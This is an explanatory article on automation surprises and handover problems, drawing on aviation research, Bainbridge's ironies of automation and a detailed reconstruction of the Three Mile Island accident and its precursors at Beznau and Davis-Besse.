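# Automation surprises and human-machine handover: what Three Mile Island and aviation accidents teach about automated vehicles and AI

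## What is an automation surprise, and what must be passed on at a handover?

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system acts, or fails to act, in a way that the person supervising it did not expect. Cruise control can produce one. A driver sets it to 110 km/h on a motorway, brakes for a queue and takes the next exit. Ten minutes later, on a road through a village, the driver presses "resume", intending to hold the current speed, and the car accelerates towards 110. No part has failed. The system still had the motorway speed in memory, but the driver had forgotten it and nothing on the dashboard gave a reminder.

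In a car, this usually ends when the driver brakes. In airliners, ships and power stations, the same kind of mismatch has contributed to serious accidents, and most of the research comes from those fields. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, pointed out that the problem also occurs outside cockpits and looked for it in everyday things. It now also arises in cars that drive themselves for part of a journey, and in AI systems that give advice or carry out tasks.

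People who work with automation often control very little by hand. They set goals for a system, watch it and step in when needed, which is called supervisory control. Lee and Seppelt explain in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that in manual control, every action produces feedback that guides the next one. A supervisor may lose some of this feedback, as when a driver whose car keeps its own lane still sees the road but no longer feels it through the wheel. A supervisor who has lost current knowledge of a process, or the practice needed to control it, is "out of the loop".

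A mode is a setting of an automated system that determines how it responds to a given input. For example, pressing "resume" accelerates a car when cruise control is on standby but does nothing when cruise control is off. Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode a person believes is active and the mode that is active. Extra modes give the supervisor more options, but according to Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, they also require the supervisor to know more about the system and to keep track of which mode it is in.

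A handover is the transfer of control from a machine to a person, along with the information the person needs to use that control. Most handover problems arise in passing on the information.

### How a surprise develops

The usual account of automation surprises comes from a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) restates it for airline crews. Well before the surprise, a pilot makes a wrong entry, or the autopilot changes mode by itself because of a sensor reading or a rule in its own logic. The crew then expects the system to do something other than what it is set up to do. They seldom notice the mismatch on the displays, and usually discover it when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend, or through the altitude where it should have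 levelled off, when there may be little time left to recover.

Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when three conditions meet: the automation acts without having just been instructed to, the crew has gaps in its understanding of how the automation works, and feedback about what the automation is doing and will do is weak. In their account, the resulting error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine whose response depends on the mode. Their evidence comes from simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots and instructors. They say most such breakdowns do no harm because skilled crews catch them.

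When automation surprises pilots, they tend to ask what the system is doing, what its reason is, how they ended up in this situation and what will happen next. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues trace these four questions to Earl Wiener, who observed crews in the cockpit as automated flight controls entered airline service. The last question is the hardest to answer from an ordinary instrument panel. Woods and Sarter observed that the mode displays of the 1990s generally showed the current configuration but gave little sign of what would follow from it.

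Researchers still disagree about where the failure lies. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts two schools. One looks for the fault in an individual's thinking, measured against a norm, which tends to lead to more training for the pilot. The other looks at how people and equipment together make sense of a situation, which tends to lead to changes across the whole cockpit.

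### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation of why a trained person can do badly at the moment of taking over. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one people would expect.

She argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves operators with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks were not chosen to suit people's strengths. They amount to watching the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

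Taking over requires practice, which the automation has removed. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. The skill of timing actions precisely fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may perform like a beginner when taking over. People also take over when something is wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

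Knowledge fades in a similar way. People most easily retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An operator also needs an up-to-date understanding of what the process is doing, which no course can supply. Manual operators, she noted, might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this understanding, but someone who must act immediately can't do that.

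Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge claimed, based on laboratory studies of vigilance going back to Norman Mackworth's work of 1950, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm must therefore monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

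When a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, a person cannot check its decisions as they happen. The operator supervising it can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to check them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

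Bainbridge's paper contains no experiment of its own, and the studies it cites do not all favour manual control. Ephrath and Young, for instance, found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Her argument therefore shows why a person may be a poor emergency backup for automation, not that automation makes things worse overall. In support of her argument, Strauch, a retired accident investigator, cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better when they controlled a system themselves than when they monitored an automatic one. Strauch's paper, a tribute that borrows the title *Ironies of Automation* from Bainbridge, regards the problems she raised as unresolved more than three decades later.

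Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical, and that systems shut down automatically where shutting down is simple and cheap. She also recognized that an instructor cannot program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as fixed responses.

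### Five ways information goes missing

The problem has two parts, loss of skill and withheld information. Withheld information is information an operator needed but did not get because of the display, manual, training or organisation, whether or not anyone intended to withhold it. This reference divides the ways this happens into five categories, which are not a standard taxonomy, and a single accident can fall into more than one.

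The first possibility is that nobody measures the thing. Lee and Seppelt recount that when paper mills automated, operators moved from the plant floor into control rooms and lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on. No engineer had thought of a smell as an instrument reading, so in the worst case the new panels included no substitute for it.

Equipment may also register a fact without showing it on the display people use. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite positioning signal, and its navigation system switched to estimating the position from speed and heading. The electronic chart kept showing the ship on its intended course and did not indicate that the quality of the data had changed. The error grew for more than 24 hours until the ship ran aground. The chart was the most convincing evidence of the ship's position but not the only evidence,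 and Lee and Seppelt add that the crew also missed lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water.

A display can mislead by showing the command sent to a device as if it were the device's actual state. Showing the actual state requires a sensor on the device itself. A lamp wired to a valve's switch changes when someone turns the switch, even if the valve has jammed. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a light of this kind led operators to believe that an open valve had closed.

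Operators can also miss information that is on display. Bainbridge warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights confuses more than it helps. Woods and Sarter distinguish the availability of data, which means only that it is present somewhere, from its observability, which depends on how much mental work a person must do to get meaning out of it. One pilot told them that changes in the small mode labels on the main flight display could always "sneak in" unless you stared at them. They therefore caution that a designer who responds to each incident by adding an alarm increases the data but may reduce what the crew can take in.

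The last gap is outside the machine, in manuals, training and messages between organisations. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught pilots a set of basic modes and left them to learn the rest on the job. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system called MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail surface. Barshi and colleagues state that the crew of the first aircraft to crash, Lion Air flight 610 in 2018, did not know about MCAS. They report that the Ethiopian Airlines crew in the second accident, in 2019, supposedly did know. The statement in Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), *The ironies of 'human factors'*, that pilots and airlines were never made aware of MCAS is therefore too broad for the second accident.

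None of these gaps is proof that anyone hid anything. An omission can occur because an engineer did not think to fit a sensor or an airline cut a lesson to save time. Concealment means that somebody knew the operator, or a regulator acting on the operator's behalf, needed a fact and chose to withhold it. The two feel the same to the person at the controls, but they require different evidence and call for different responses. Establishing concealment usually requires records of what people knew and decided. A better display can fix an omission but does little when an organisation has a reason to withhold information.

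### What a person needs at a handover

Suppose an automatic system stops, or is about to stop, and a person must take over. That person needs to know:

- the current state of the process, such as an aircraft's speed, height and attitude
- what has failed, and which instruments or functions still work
- what the machine was doing up to that moment, including any correction it was holding
- how much time is left before the situation becomes unrecoverable

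The third item is easy to overlook. An autopilot can hold a wing level as ice builds up on it, but if the autopilot disconnects without warning, its correction stops and the pilot has to deal with the whole disturbance at once. Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control. They write that in a good human crew, the pilot flying would have mentioned earlier how much effort the aircraft was taking, a comparison Donald Norman had also used. They would like automation to give graded warnings as it nears its limits, before the pilot has to take over, because a single alarm tends to come too early or too late.

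The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design standards from the US aviation regulator, already covers part of the list. It calls for systems that keep users informed of their operating mode, intent, function and output, and of any failure or degradation. The requirement omits the time available, which determines whether a handover makes sense at all. Bainbridge argued that a person can work out what is happening if the process can be left alone for several minutes. With less time, an operator can use responses practised in a simulator. If the failure takes only seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. She thought engineers should not build the process if they cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

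Automated cars have made the time available for a handover a concern for the general public. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into levels by how they divide the work between driver and system. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to act without warning. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system performs the complete driving task under set conditions. The driver may look away but must resume driving after a takeover request, which some regulations call a transition demand. At Level 4, the system also performs the complete task under set conditions, but it does not depend on a person to take over. If nobody does, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping. Because people often confused Levels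 3 and 4, clarifying the boundary was a chief aim of the 2021 revision, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

At Level 2, the driver must watch the road for long periods, which Bainbridge thought people could not do, though a road offers more to look at than the displays in Mackworth's laboratory. At Level 3, the driver no longer has to watch but must still take over suddenly, and may have had no reason to follow the traffic for the past twenty minutes. At Level 4, the driver has to do neither as long as the car stays within the conditions its makers designed it for.

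## What did the control room at Three Mile Island show its operators?

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, a valve at its second reactor, TMI-2, opened to relieve pressure and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The operators had an indicator light for the valve on their panel, and they believed it was shut. Later that year, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island estimated that the metal casing had failed on around 90% of the fuel rods, although almost all the radioactive iodine that escaped from the fuel stayed inside the plant.

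Four men dealt with the early stages of the accident. Edward Frederick and Craig Faust were the control room operators, Fred Scheimann was their foreman, and William Zewe supervised both of the station's reactors. The utility (Metropolitan Edison) and the reactor's maker (Babcock & Wilcox) had trained them, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had licensed them.

### How the reactor kept cool

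TMI-2 was a pressurised-water reactor. Pumps drove water, the coolant, around a closed loop. The coolant picked up heat from the uranium fuel in the core and passed it, in the steam generators, to a separate supply of water, the feedwater. The feedwater boiled, and its steam drove a turbine. The coolant was far hotter than 100°C but stayed liquid because the loop held it at about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the pressure drops too far for the temperature, the coolant reaches saturation, the point at which it starts to boil. Steam carries heat away from the fuel much less effectively than water does.

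The pressurizer, a tank connected to the loop, controlled the pressure. It held water with a cushion of steam above it. Steam, unlike water, compresses easily, so the cushion absorbed changes in volume as the coolant warmed and cooled. If water filled the tank, the cushion would disappear, pressure would become hard to control and the equipment might be damaged. Operators called this "going solid" and were trained to prevent it.

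The relief valve sat on top of the pressurizer. When pressure rose too high, the valve opened and released steam and water through a drain pipe into a tank on the floor of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. If the relief valve stuck open, operators could stop the flow by closing the block valve, a second valve on the same line. The plant also had emergency pumps for high pressure injection, which could add about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute if the loop leaked.

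No instrument measured how much water covered the core. Operators judged the amount of water in the loop mainly from the level in the pressurizer.

### The first eight minutes

At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., with the reactor at 97% power, the feedwater pumps began to stop. The probable cause was a fault in the polishers, machines that remove dissolved minerals from the feedwater. Water had leaked into the compressed-air system that operated their valves, as it had at least twice before.

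The turbine shut down two seconds after the first pump. With no feedwater to remove its heat, the coolant grew hotter, expanded and squeezed the steam in the pressurizer. The relief valve opened at 2,255 psi, as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and halted the chain reaction. Radioactive material in the fuel kept producing about 6% of the previous heat, enough to damage the core if nothing removed it.

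For the first 13 seconds of the accident, the plant responded normally to the loss of its turbine. By then the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi, and the relief valve should have closed. It stuck open, but its light on the panel went out, as it would have in an ordinary shutdown.

The crew also wrongly believed that the steam generators were getting feedwater. Three emergency pumps had started automatically, and 14 seconds into the accident an operator saw that they were running. However, a closed valve on each of the two supply lines blocked the water. The panel had a light for each valve. A yellow maintenance tag hid one light, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry after about a minute and 45 seconds.

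Eight minutes into the accident, Faust checked the valve lights, found the two closed valves and opened them. Workers had closed them two days earlier for a routine test. Investigators could not establish whether the workers forgot to reopen them or somebody closed them again by mistake. Metropolitan Edison did not systematically check valve positions at shift changes, so a valve left shut after a test could stay shut for several shifts. The missing feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome, but finding the closed valves took attention that the crew needed for the open relief valve.

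### The relief-valve light

The relief valve was "pilot-operated". To open it, the control system sent electric power to a solenoid, a coil that acts as a magnet. The solenoid moved a small pilot valve, which let the pressure in the system open the main valve. To close the relief valve, the control system cut the power, and both valves were supposed to close.

The light on the panel showed whether the valve's solenoid had power. Cutting that power was the command to close, so the light would have gone out whether the valve closed fully, closed halfway or did not move. It was therefore a command indication, which shows what a device was told to do, rather than a state indication, which shows what the device was measured to have done.

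About a year before the accident, the relief valve at TMI-2 stuck open, and Metropolitan Edison added an indicator light to the control room in response. The plant's managers therefore had reason to know that the valve could stick open. The light gave operators some information about the valve, but it could not show a mechanical jam. It may even have made matters worse, because without it operators would have had to look for other evidence of the valve's position.

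The utility's quality assurance programme covered only equipment classed as "safety-related", which was all the NRC required. The relief valve was outside that class, so the programme did not require anyone to question the engineers' decision to connect the light to the solenoid's power, though this does not explain why they made that decision.

The crew lacked the valve's true position because of an omission. The President's Commission described a light that showed the wrong thing, and did not describe anyone hiding the position from the crew. It also found that the written emergency procedure for a relief valve stuck open did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant unless operators closed the block valve.

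### Why a rising water level misled the crew

Normally, the level in the pressurizer and the pressure in the loop rose and fell together. On 28 March, the level rose while the pressure fell. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 a.m. and later testified that he had never seen this combination. But it had appeared in 1977 at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, Davis-Besse in Ohio, and a relief valve had also stuck open at Beznau in Switzerland in 1974.

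The water level in the pressurizer rose for several reasons. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the operators started a pump to add water because the coolant was shrinking as it cooled. By 48 seconds, the pump was adding more water than the relief valve was letting out. The steam generators then boiled dry, so the coolant warmed again and expanded into the pressurizer.

At two minutes, pressure had fallen so far that high pressure injection came on automatically, and its two large pumps pushed the level even higher. About two and a half minutes later, Frederick shut down one pump and reduced the flow from the other, cutting injection from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. He later testified that the rising level "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive", and that he expected the system to go solid.

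Five and a half minutes into the accident, the coolant reached saturation. Steam bubbles formed in the loop and pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer. As far as the crew could tell, the plant now had even more water. They began draining coolant from the loop through a pipe called the let-down line.

The gauge correctly showed that the pressurizer was filling up. The mistake was to treat its level as a measure of the water in the whole system. This worked as long as the rest of the loop was full of liquid, but once steam took up space around the fuel, the water level could be high in the pressurizer while it fell in the core.

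Believing that the relief valve was shut also made the operators trust the gauge more. If no coolant could escape, a rising level meant that the pumps were adding too much, so reducing the injection made sense. But the valve was open, and reducing the injection removed the core's protection. For over four hours the crew worried about overfilling the system and did not realise that they might have too little water.

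There was evidence against their view on the panel. Pressure was falling while the coolant's temperature had become constant, and investigators later judged that this should have alerted the crew to a leak. That is easier to see afterwards, once the relevant readings have been picked out. To recognise boiling, the operators had to consider temperature and pressure together and know what the combination implied. They were broadly familiar with saturation but had no specific training in its dangers. Woods and Sarter's distinction between available and observable data, which they drew for aircraft displays, fits this case well.

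In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons (about 120,000 litres) of coolant, more than a third of the coolant in the system, escaped through the relief valve and the let-down line. The President's Commission concluded that the crew would have prevented damage to the core, even with the relief valve open, if they had not reduced the injection. The better-known light concealed the leak, but the crew reduced the injection because of the pressurizer gauge, so the gauge was at least as important.

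### Evidence that the valve was open

The operators' closest thing to a measurement of the relief valve's position was the temperature in the drain pipe below it. Hot coolant passing through an open valve heats the pipe. One emergency procedure gave 200°F (93°C) as a sign that the valve was open, and another told operators to close the block valve at 130°F (54°C).

The pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks before the accident because the relief valve or another valve was leaking slightly, so a temperature that should have caused alarm had become normal. Nobody had closed the block valve, which put the plant in breach of its own procedure. Zewe testified that he had found readings of about 198°F in the logs and could remember some just over 200°F.

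Zewe remembered seeing temperatures of around 230°F (110°C) during the accident, while the recorded data went up to 285°F (141°C). The crew thought this was heat left over from the valve's brief opening. That was reasonable at first, since the valve had opened and a pipe takes time to cool, but it became less plausible the longer the pipe stayed hot. The operators could not easily tell when to give up the explanation, because Metropolitan Edison had not given them adequate information about the temperatures to expect after the valve opened.

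The operators had two pieces of evidence about the valve, a light and a temperature reading. The light was the worse evidence, but it was easier to read because it was either on or off. The temperature responded to the actual flow, although the operators had to interpret it, and weeks of leakage had made high readings seem harmless.

The drain tank received whatever came through the valve, so its gauge could have helped operators notice the leak. But they had to go behind the main control panel to read it. The tank overflowed into the sump, a pit that collects water at the bottom of the containment building. Over the next two hours, other signs of the leak reached the control room.

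| Time | What was happening | What reached the control room | How the crew responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:11 a.m. | Coolant from the drain tank was flowing into the sump | An alarm for high water in the sump | They did not connect it with the relief valve |
| 4:20 a.m. | Steam bubbles were forcing water away from the fuel | A neutron count above normal | They did not recognise it as a sign of steam in the core |
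| From about 4:20 a.m. | Escaping steam was heating the containment building | Rising temperature and pressure in the building | They turned on cooling equipment and fans |
| Before 4:39 a.m. | More than 6 feet (1.8 metres) of water had collected in the sump | A telephone call from another building, which the control room computer confirmed | Frederick did not know where the water came from and recommended stopping the sump pumps |
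| Soon after 5:00 a.m. | The main coolant pumps were moving steam as well as water | Severe vibration in the pumps | They shut down two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41 |
| About 6:00 a.m. | Gas pressure had ruptured the casing of at least a few fuel rods | Radiation alarms from the containment building | Managers and engineers discussed the situation by telephone |

Several of these responses made sense for the symptom each one addressed. Fans cool a hot building, stopping the sump pumps keeps possibly radioactive water inside it, and shutting down a violently shaking pump protects it from damage. But the crew was treating the effects of a leak it had not diagnosed. Stopping all four main pumps ended the forced flow of coolant through the core.

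In a conference call shortly after 6 a.m., Leland Rogers, the Babcock & Wilcox representative at the site, asked whether the block valve was shut. Kunder did not know and sent someone to find out. Rogers remembered being told that it was shut. The operators actually closed it at 6:22 a.m.

It is still unclear who prompted the crew to close the block valve. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. In each account, the crew acted because of someone's question or suggestion, or as a last resort, and in none did an operator conclude from a display that the relief valve was open.

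Closing the block valve stopped the leak, and the pressure began to rise, but the water had already fallen below the top of the core. By 6:48 a.m., as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot (3.7-metre) core may have been out of the water. The crew did not yet understand how much water they had lost, and they did not restore high pressure injection at a high rate until about 7:20 a.m. They then kept it on for only 18 minutes.

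### Alarms, instruments and the Essex study

The President's Commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident, but it also blamed deficiencies in the control room and elsewhere. Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed the plant, had never systematically assessed how well the control room would serve operators in a serious accident.

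More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and operators could not silence the minor ones to make the important ones stand out. Burns and Roe had recognised this danger during the design but never solved it. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Faust testified, adding that it gave the crew no useful information.

The alarms were little more informative on an ordinary day. One shift supervisor testified that he had never known fewer than 52 to be lit. Operators could not take a lit alarm as a sign that something unusual had happened unless they remembered which ones were already lit.

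A computer printed a list of alarms that could have helped the crew reconstruct the order of events, but the printer fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point, losing some of the information. The first few minutes of the accident mattered most, so a printout this late was useful mainly to investigators. Several instruments also went off their scales because their designers had not built them to follow an accident. An off-scale reading shows that a value is beyond the limit, but not how far beyond or whether it is getting better or worse.

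Some of the faults came from poor maintenance. Inspectors found that many control room instruments were out of calibration and that maintenance tags hung across the panels. After an incident in April 1978, an operator had complained to his superiors about problems with the control room, but the utility did nothing to correct them.

The best record of the accident came from the reactimeter, a data recorder that the NRC did not require plants to have. Babcock & Wilcox had installed it for the reactor's start-up and never removed it. Investigators used the large amount of information it preserved to study the events in order and at their own pace, which the crew could not do during the accident.

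In 1980 the Essex Corporation published an evaluation of the control room. The firm specialised in human factors, the study of how equipment suits the people who use it. Its researchers built a full-scale mock-up and had the crew walk through the accident in it. A mock-up shows what a person can see and reach from a given position better than a drawing of a panel does. The researchers also measured the panels against the size of the people who might work at them.

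The crew already knew that the relief valve had been open when they took part in the walk-through, and knowing the answer can change how people remember a confusing situation. The measurements of sight lines are firmer evidence because they do not depend on memory.

Better sight lines would have helped the crew see the drain-tank gauge and the light behind the maintenance tag. The crew could already see the relief-valve light, and moving it would not have changed when it went out, because it followed the solenoid's power supply.

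## Would better information have prevented the Three Mile Island accident?

If the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island had shown the valve's real position, the crew would probably have closed the block valve much sooner. The best evidence comes from Beznau, a Swiss power station where a relief valve stuck open in 1974 and an operator isolated it within minutes. The crew also did not know that a leak from the top of the pressurizer can make its water level rise, and knowing this would have protected the core. Several engineers in the United States had worked this out before the accident, but nobody told the people running the reactors.

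### Three valves that stuck open

*Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences* (Ross, 1979) gave US reactor operators the records of the Beznau incident. The records included a 1974 report by Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, and an NRC memo about a telephone call with Swiss officials in May 1979.

On 20 August 1974, one of the two turbines at Beznau's first reactor shut down after a disturbance on the electricity grid. Dump valves should have released the steam the turbine no longer used, but a wiring fault kept them shut. Technicians had tested the control circuit in two halves after maintenance, and both halves passed because the fault lay where they joined. The coolant heated up and two relief valves opened. One closed about 11 seconds later. The other stayed open because its cast-iron frame, which had a hidden flaw, broke.

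The pressure fell, the coolant began to boil, and steam pushed water into the pressurizer until the level rose past the top of the gauge. The Three Mile Island crew faced the same misleading combination of low pressure and a high pressurizer level five years later. At Beznau, the high level also kept the emergency pumps from starting, because they needed both the pressure and the level to be low. The pumps started about 11 minutes after the reactor shut down, after an operator had stopped the leak and the level had dropped.

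The operator had closed the isolation valve two to three minutes after the shutdown. According to the Swiss officials, a limit switch on the relief valve's stem showed that the valve was open. A limit switch responds to a part's physical position, so this signal indicated the valve's state. The operator could also see temperature and pressure rising in the relief tank, Beznau's counterpart to the drain tank at Three Mile Island. Ashok Thadani, who wrote the NRC memo, concluded that these readings appeared to have been enough for a reasonably quick diagnosis.

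The evidence for the switch is weaker than this suggests. Among the documents Ross sent, it appears only in the notes of a telephone call made almost five years after the event, and the time of two to three minutes comes from a verbal report. In 1974, Westinghouse's inspectors had recommended two new alarms so that operators would know for certain whether each relief valve opened. They would have had little reason to do so if the existing indication was clear. They proposed to trigger the alarms from the pressure signals that controlled the valves, so the alarms would have been command indications, with the same weakness as the light at Three Mile Island.

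The second valve stuck on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, the Babcock & Wilcox plant in Ohio. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, recalled decades later in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that his crew switched off high pressure injection early because the pressurizer level was rising. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, when the pressure had fallen from 2,255 to 875 psi. Neither Derivan's article nor the Commission's findings describe how the panel displayed the valve's position, so it is unclear whether the crew had a measurement of it, a light showing only the command sent to the valve, or no light.

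| | Beznau 1, 1974 | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island 2, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor power | 76% at shutdown | About 9% | 97% |
| Feedwater | Main supply kept running | Interrupted | None for eight minutes |
| Indication of valve position | Limit switch on the stem | Unclear | Light showing power to the solenoid |
| Emergency injection | Started after the leak had stopped | Crew switched it off early | Crew cut it sharply within five minutes |
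| Time to isolate the valve | 2 to 3 minutes after shutdown | About 20 minutes | 142 minutes |
| Damage to the fuel | None | No serious consequences | Severe |

The limit switch explains only part of the difference between three minutes and 142. Beznau's operators still had their main feedwater, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island spent the first minutes dealing with its loss. The relief-tank readings also helped at Beznau, but at Three Mile Island the equivalent gauge was behind the main panel. Davis-Besse was running at such low power that its fuel produced far less heat after shutdown, which gave the crew more time. Beznau still supports the claim that an operator with a direct reading can find the leak even while the pressurizer level is rising.

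### Why the valve's position was only half the problem

Derivan recalls that the crew at Davis-Besse were reluctant to restart the injection pumps even after they had found the open valve and understood why the pressurizer level had gone off the scale. The gauge still showed a full pressurizer, and they had been trained not to fill it.

According to Derivan, Babcock & Wilcox taught operators to control water injection so that the pumps never filled the pressurizer completely. This rule was right for a leak from a water-filled part of the loop, where pressure and level fall together, but wrong for a leak from the steam at the top of the pressurizer, where the coolant boils and the level rises. Derivan says the company had not understood this, and its simulator training reflected the mistake. An operator who broke the rule would fail the company's certification exam.

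All five licensed operators involved at Davis-Besse either helped switch off the pumps or went along with it. Eighteen months later, the crew at Three Mile Island did much the same. Derivan counts about a dozen operators across the two plants, which makes individual carelessness an unlikely explanation.

A better light would have helped the operators stop the leak, and better training would have helped them keep the pumps on. Either would probably have saved the core, since the Commission found that full injection alone would have been enough.

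### The warnings that operators never received

Babcock & Wilcox already had the missing lesson about the pressurizer level in writing. On 1 November 1977, an engineer named Kelly wrote a memo about the Davis-Besse crew's decision to stop injection. He asked for colleagues' "thoughts" and suggested guidelines for operators. The head of training was on the distribution list. Derivan thinks the memo was too tentative and missed the central point, that the level had risen because the coolant was boiling.

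A colleague named Walters replied nine days later, after talking to the training department. He wrote that the crew had responded correctly given their training. He also assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak, which the event at Davis-Besse had just contradicted.

Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the company then gave a stronger warning and asked for more precise instructions to operators. He wrote that if the same thing had happened at full power, the core might well have been uncovered and the fuel damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found two more warnings from outside the company. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, analysed how the level could rise while pressure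 fell. His work reached Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, but none of them alerted the utilities before the accident.

Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before Three Mile Island, and the company did not tell its customers about these failures. Westinghouse's inspectors intended their 1974 report on the incident at Beznau for both the Swiss plant and their colleagues at Westinghouse. Ross's letter sending the report to US operators is dated 25 September 1979, more than five years after the Beznau incident and six months after Three Mile Island.

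The evidence suggests that these failures to pass on information were omissions more than concealment. Walters believed that the crew had done the right thing, so he was not hiding a danger he had recognised. The company knew about the nine stuck valves, so its silence about them is harder to excuse, but proving concealment would require evidence that someone recognised that customers needed the information and decided to withhold it.

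### Was it operator error?

The President's Commission called operator action the major factor, but it also found that deficient training had left the crew unprepared, that some procedures were inadequate, and that the manufacturer and the regulator had disregarded warnings. People can therefore support either side of the argument by quoting different findings.

The Commission's staff report on the control room concluded that the operators had sufficient information. The Essex Corporation disagreed after its mock-up study and blamed the equipment, the information, the procedures and the training. Part of this dispute is about what "sufficient" means. Someone who knew that a rising level and a falling pressure can mean a leak could have diagnosed one from the available readings. But the crew had learned that a rising level meant too much water, so for them the same readings supported the wrong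 conclusion. The staff report's standard is reasonable for judging whether the data existed, but it does not explain why two crews made the same mistake.

Later assessments have tended to look for causes beyond the operators' actions. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* lists the lack of a true valve-position indicator among the root causes and states that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate substitute. It also lists the layout of the cooling pipes as a cause. Steam trapped in the pipes stopped the coolant from circulating by itself, which no change to the control panel would have fixed.

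Derivan accepts that the operators made errors later in the accident but denies that reducing the injection was one, because they did what their training required. He speculates that investigators deliberately avoided naming Babcock & Wilcox's misunderstanding as the root cause. He thinks they feared questions about other reactors and did not want to influence a coming lawsuit between the plant's owner and the manufacturer, which was settled in 1983. He offers no record of such a decision, and the Commission did criticise both the training and the manufacturer's handling of Davis-Besse. He also has a personal stake, because he supervised a crew that took the same action. The memos and the behaviour of the two crews support his case much better than his theory about the investigators' motives does. The term "moral crumple zone" now describes the kind of blame he objects to.

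Statistics on human error do little to show whether better information would have prevented the accident. *Human Engineering Guide to Control Room Evaluation* (Mallory, Fleger and colleagues, 1980) cites studies that attribute between 15% and 66% of safety failures at nuclear plants to people. These estimates probably differ in what they count as human error as well as in how often people err. Mallory and colleagues saw the purpose of a control room review as finding and removing the causes of operator error, so for them calling something an error was the first step.

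### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better information could prevent accidents of this kind. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that they are inherent in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He considered a system complex if its parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily understand, and tightly coupled if a failure spreads quickly and leaves little time to work out what is happening. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

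Three Mile Island fits Perrow's theory because separate faults in the feedwater system and the relief valve combined within seconds. Perrow also distrusted added safety devices because each one creates new interactions. The misleading relief-valve light was one such later addition.

An event soon after the accident further supports his view. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 80-10* describes a short circuit in a 24-volt supply at a reactor running at full power. The short circuit opened the relief valve and disabled much of the control room's instrumentation, and the operators doubted the readings that remained. A display of the valve's true position would help little if the fault that opened the valve could also disable the display.

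By 1979 this particular combination was no longer a surprise, which is a difficulty for Perrow's argument. It had happened at Beznau and Davis-Besse, and three people in the United States had warned about it in writing. Beznau's operators faced two unrelated equipment failures in a similar plant and contained them. The President's Commission also pointed to a 1974 federal safety study, which showed that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks the NRC concentrated on. Based on that study's figures, the United States should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within the 400 or so reactor years it had accumulated.

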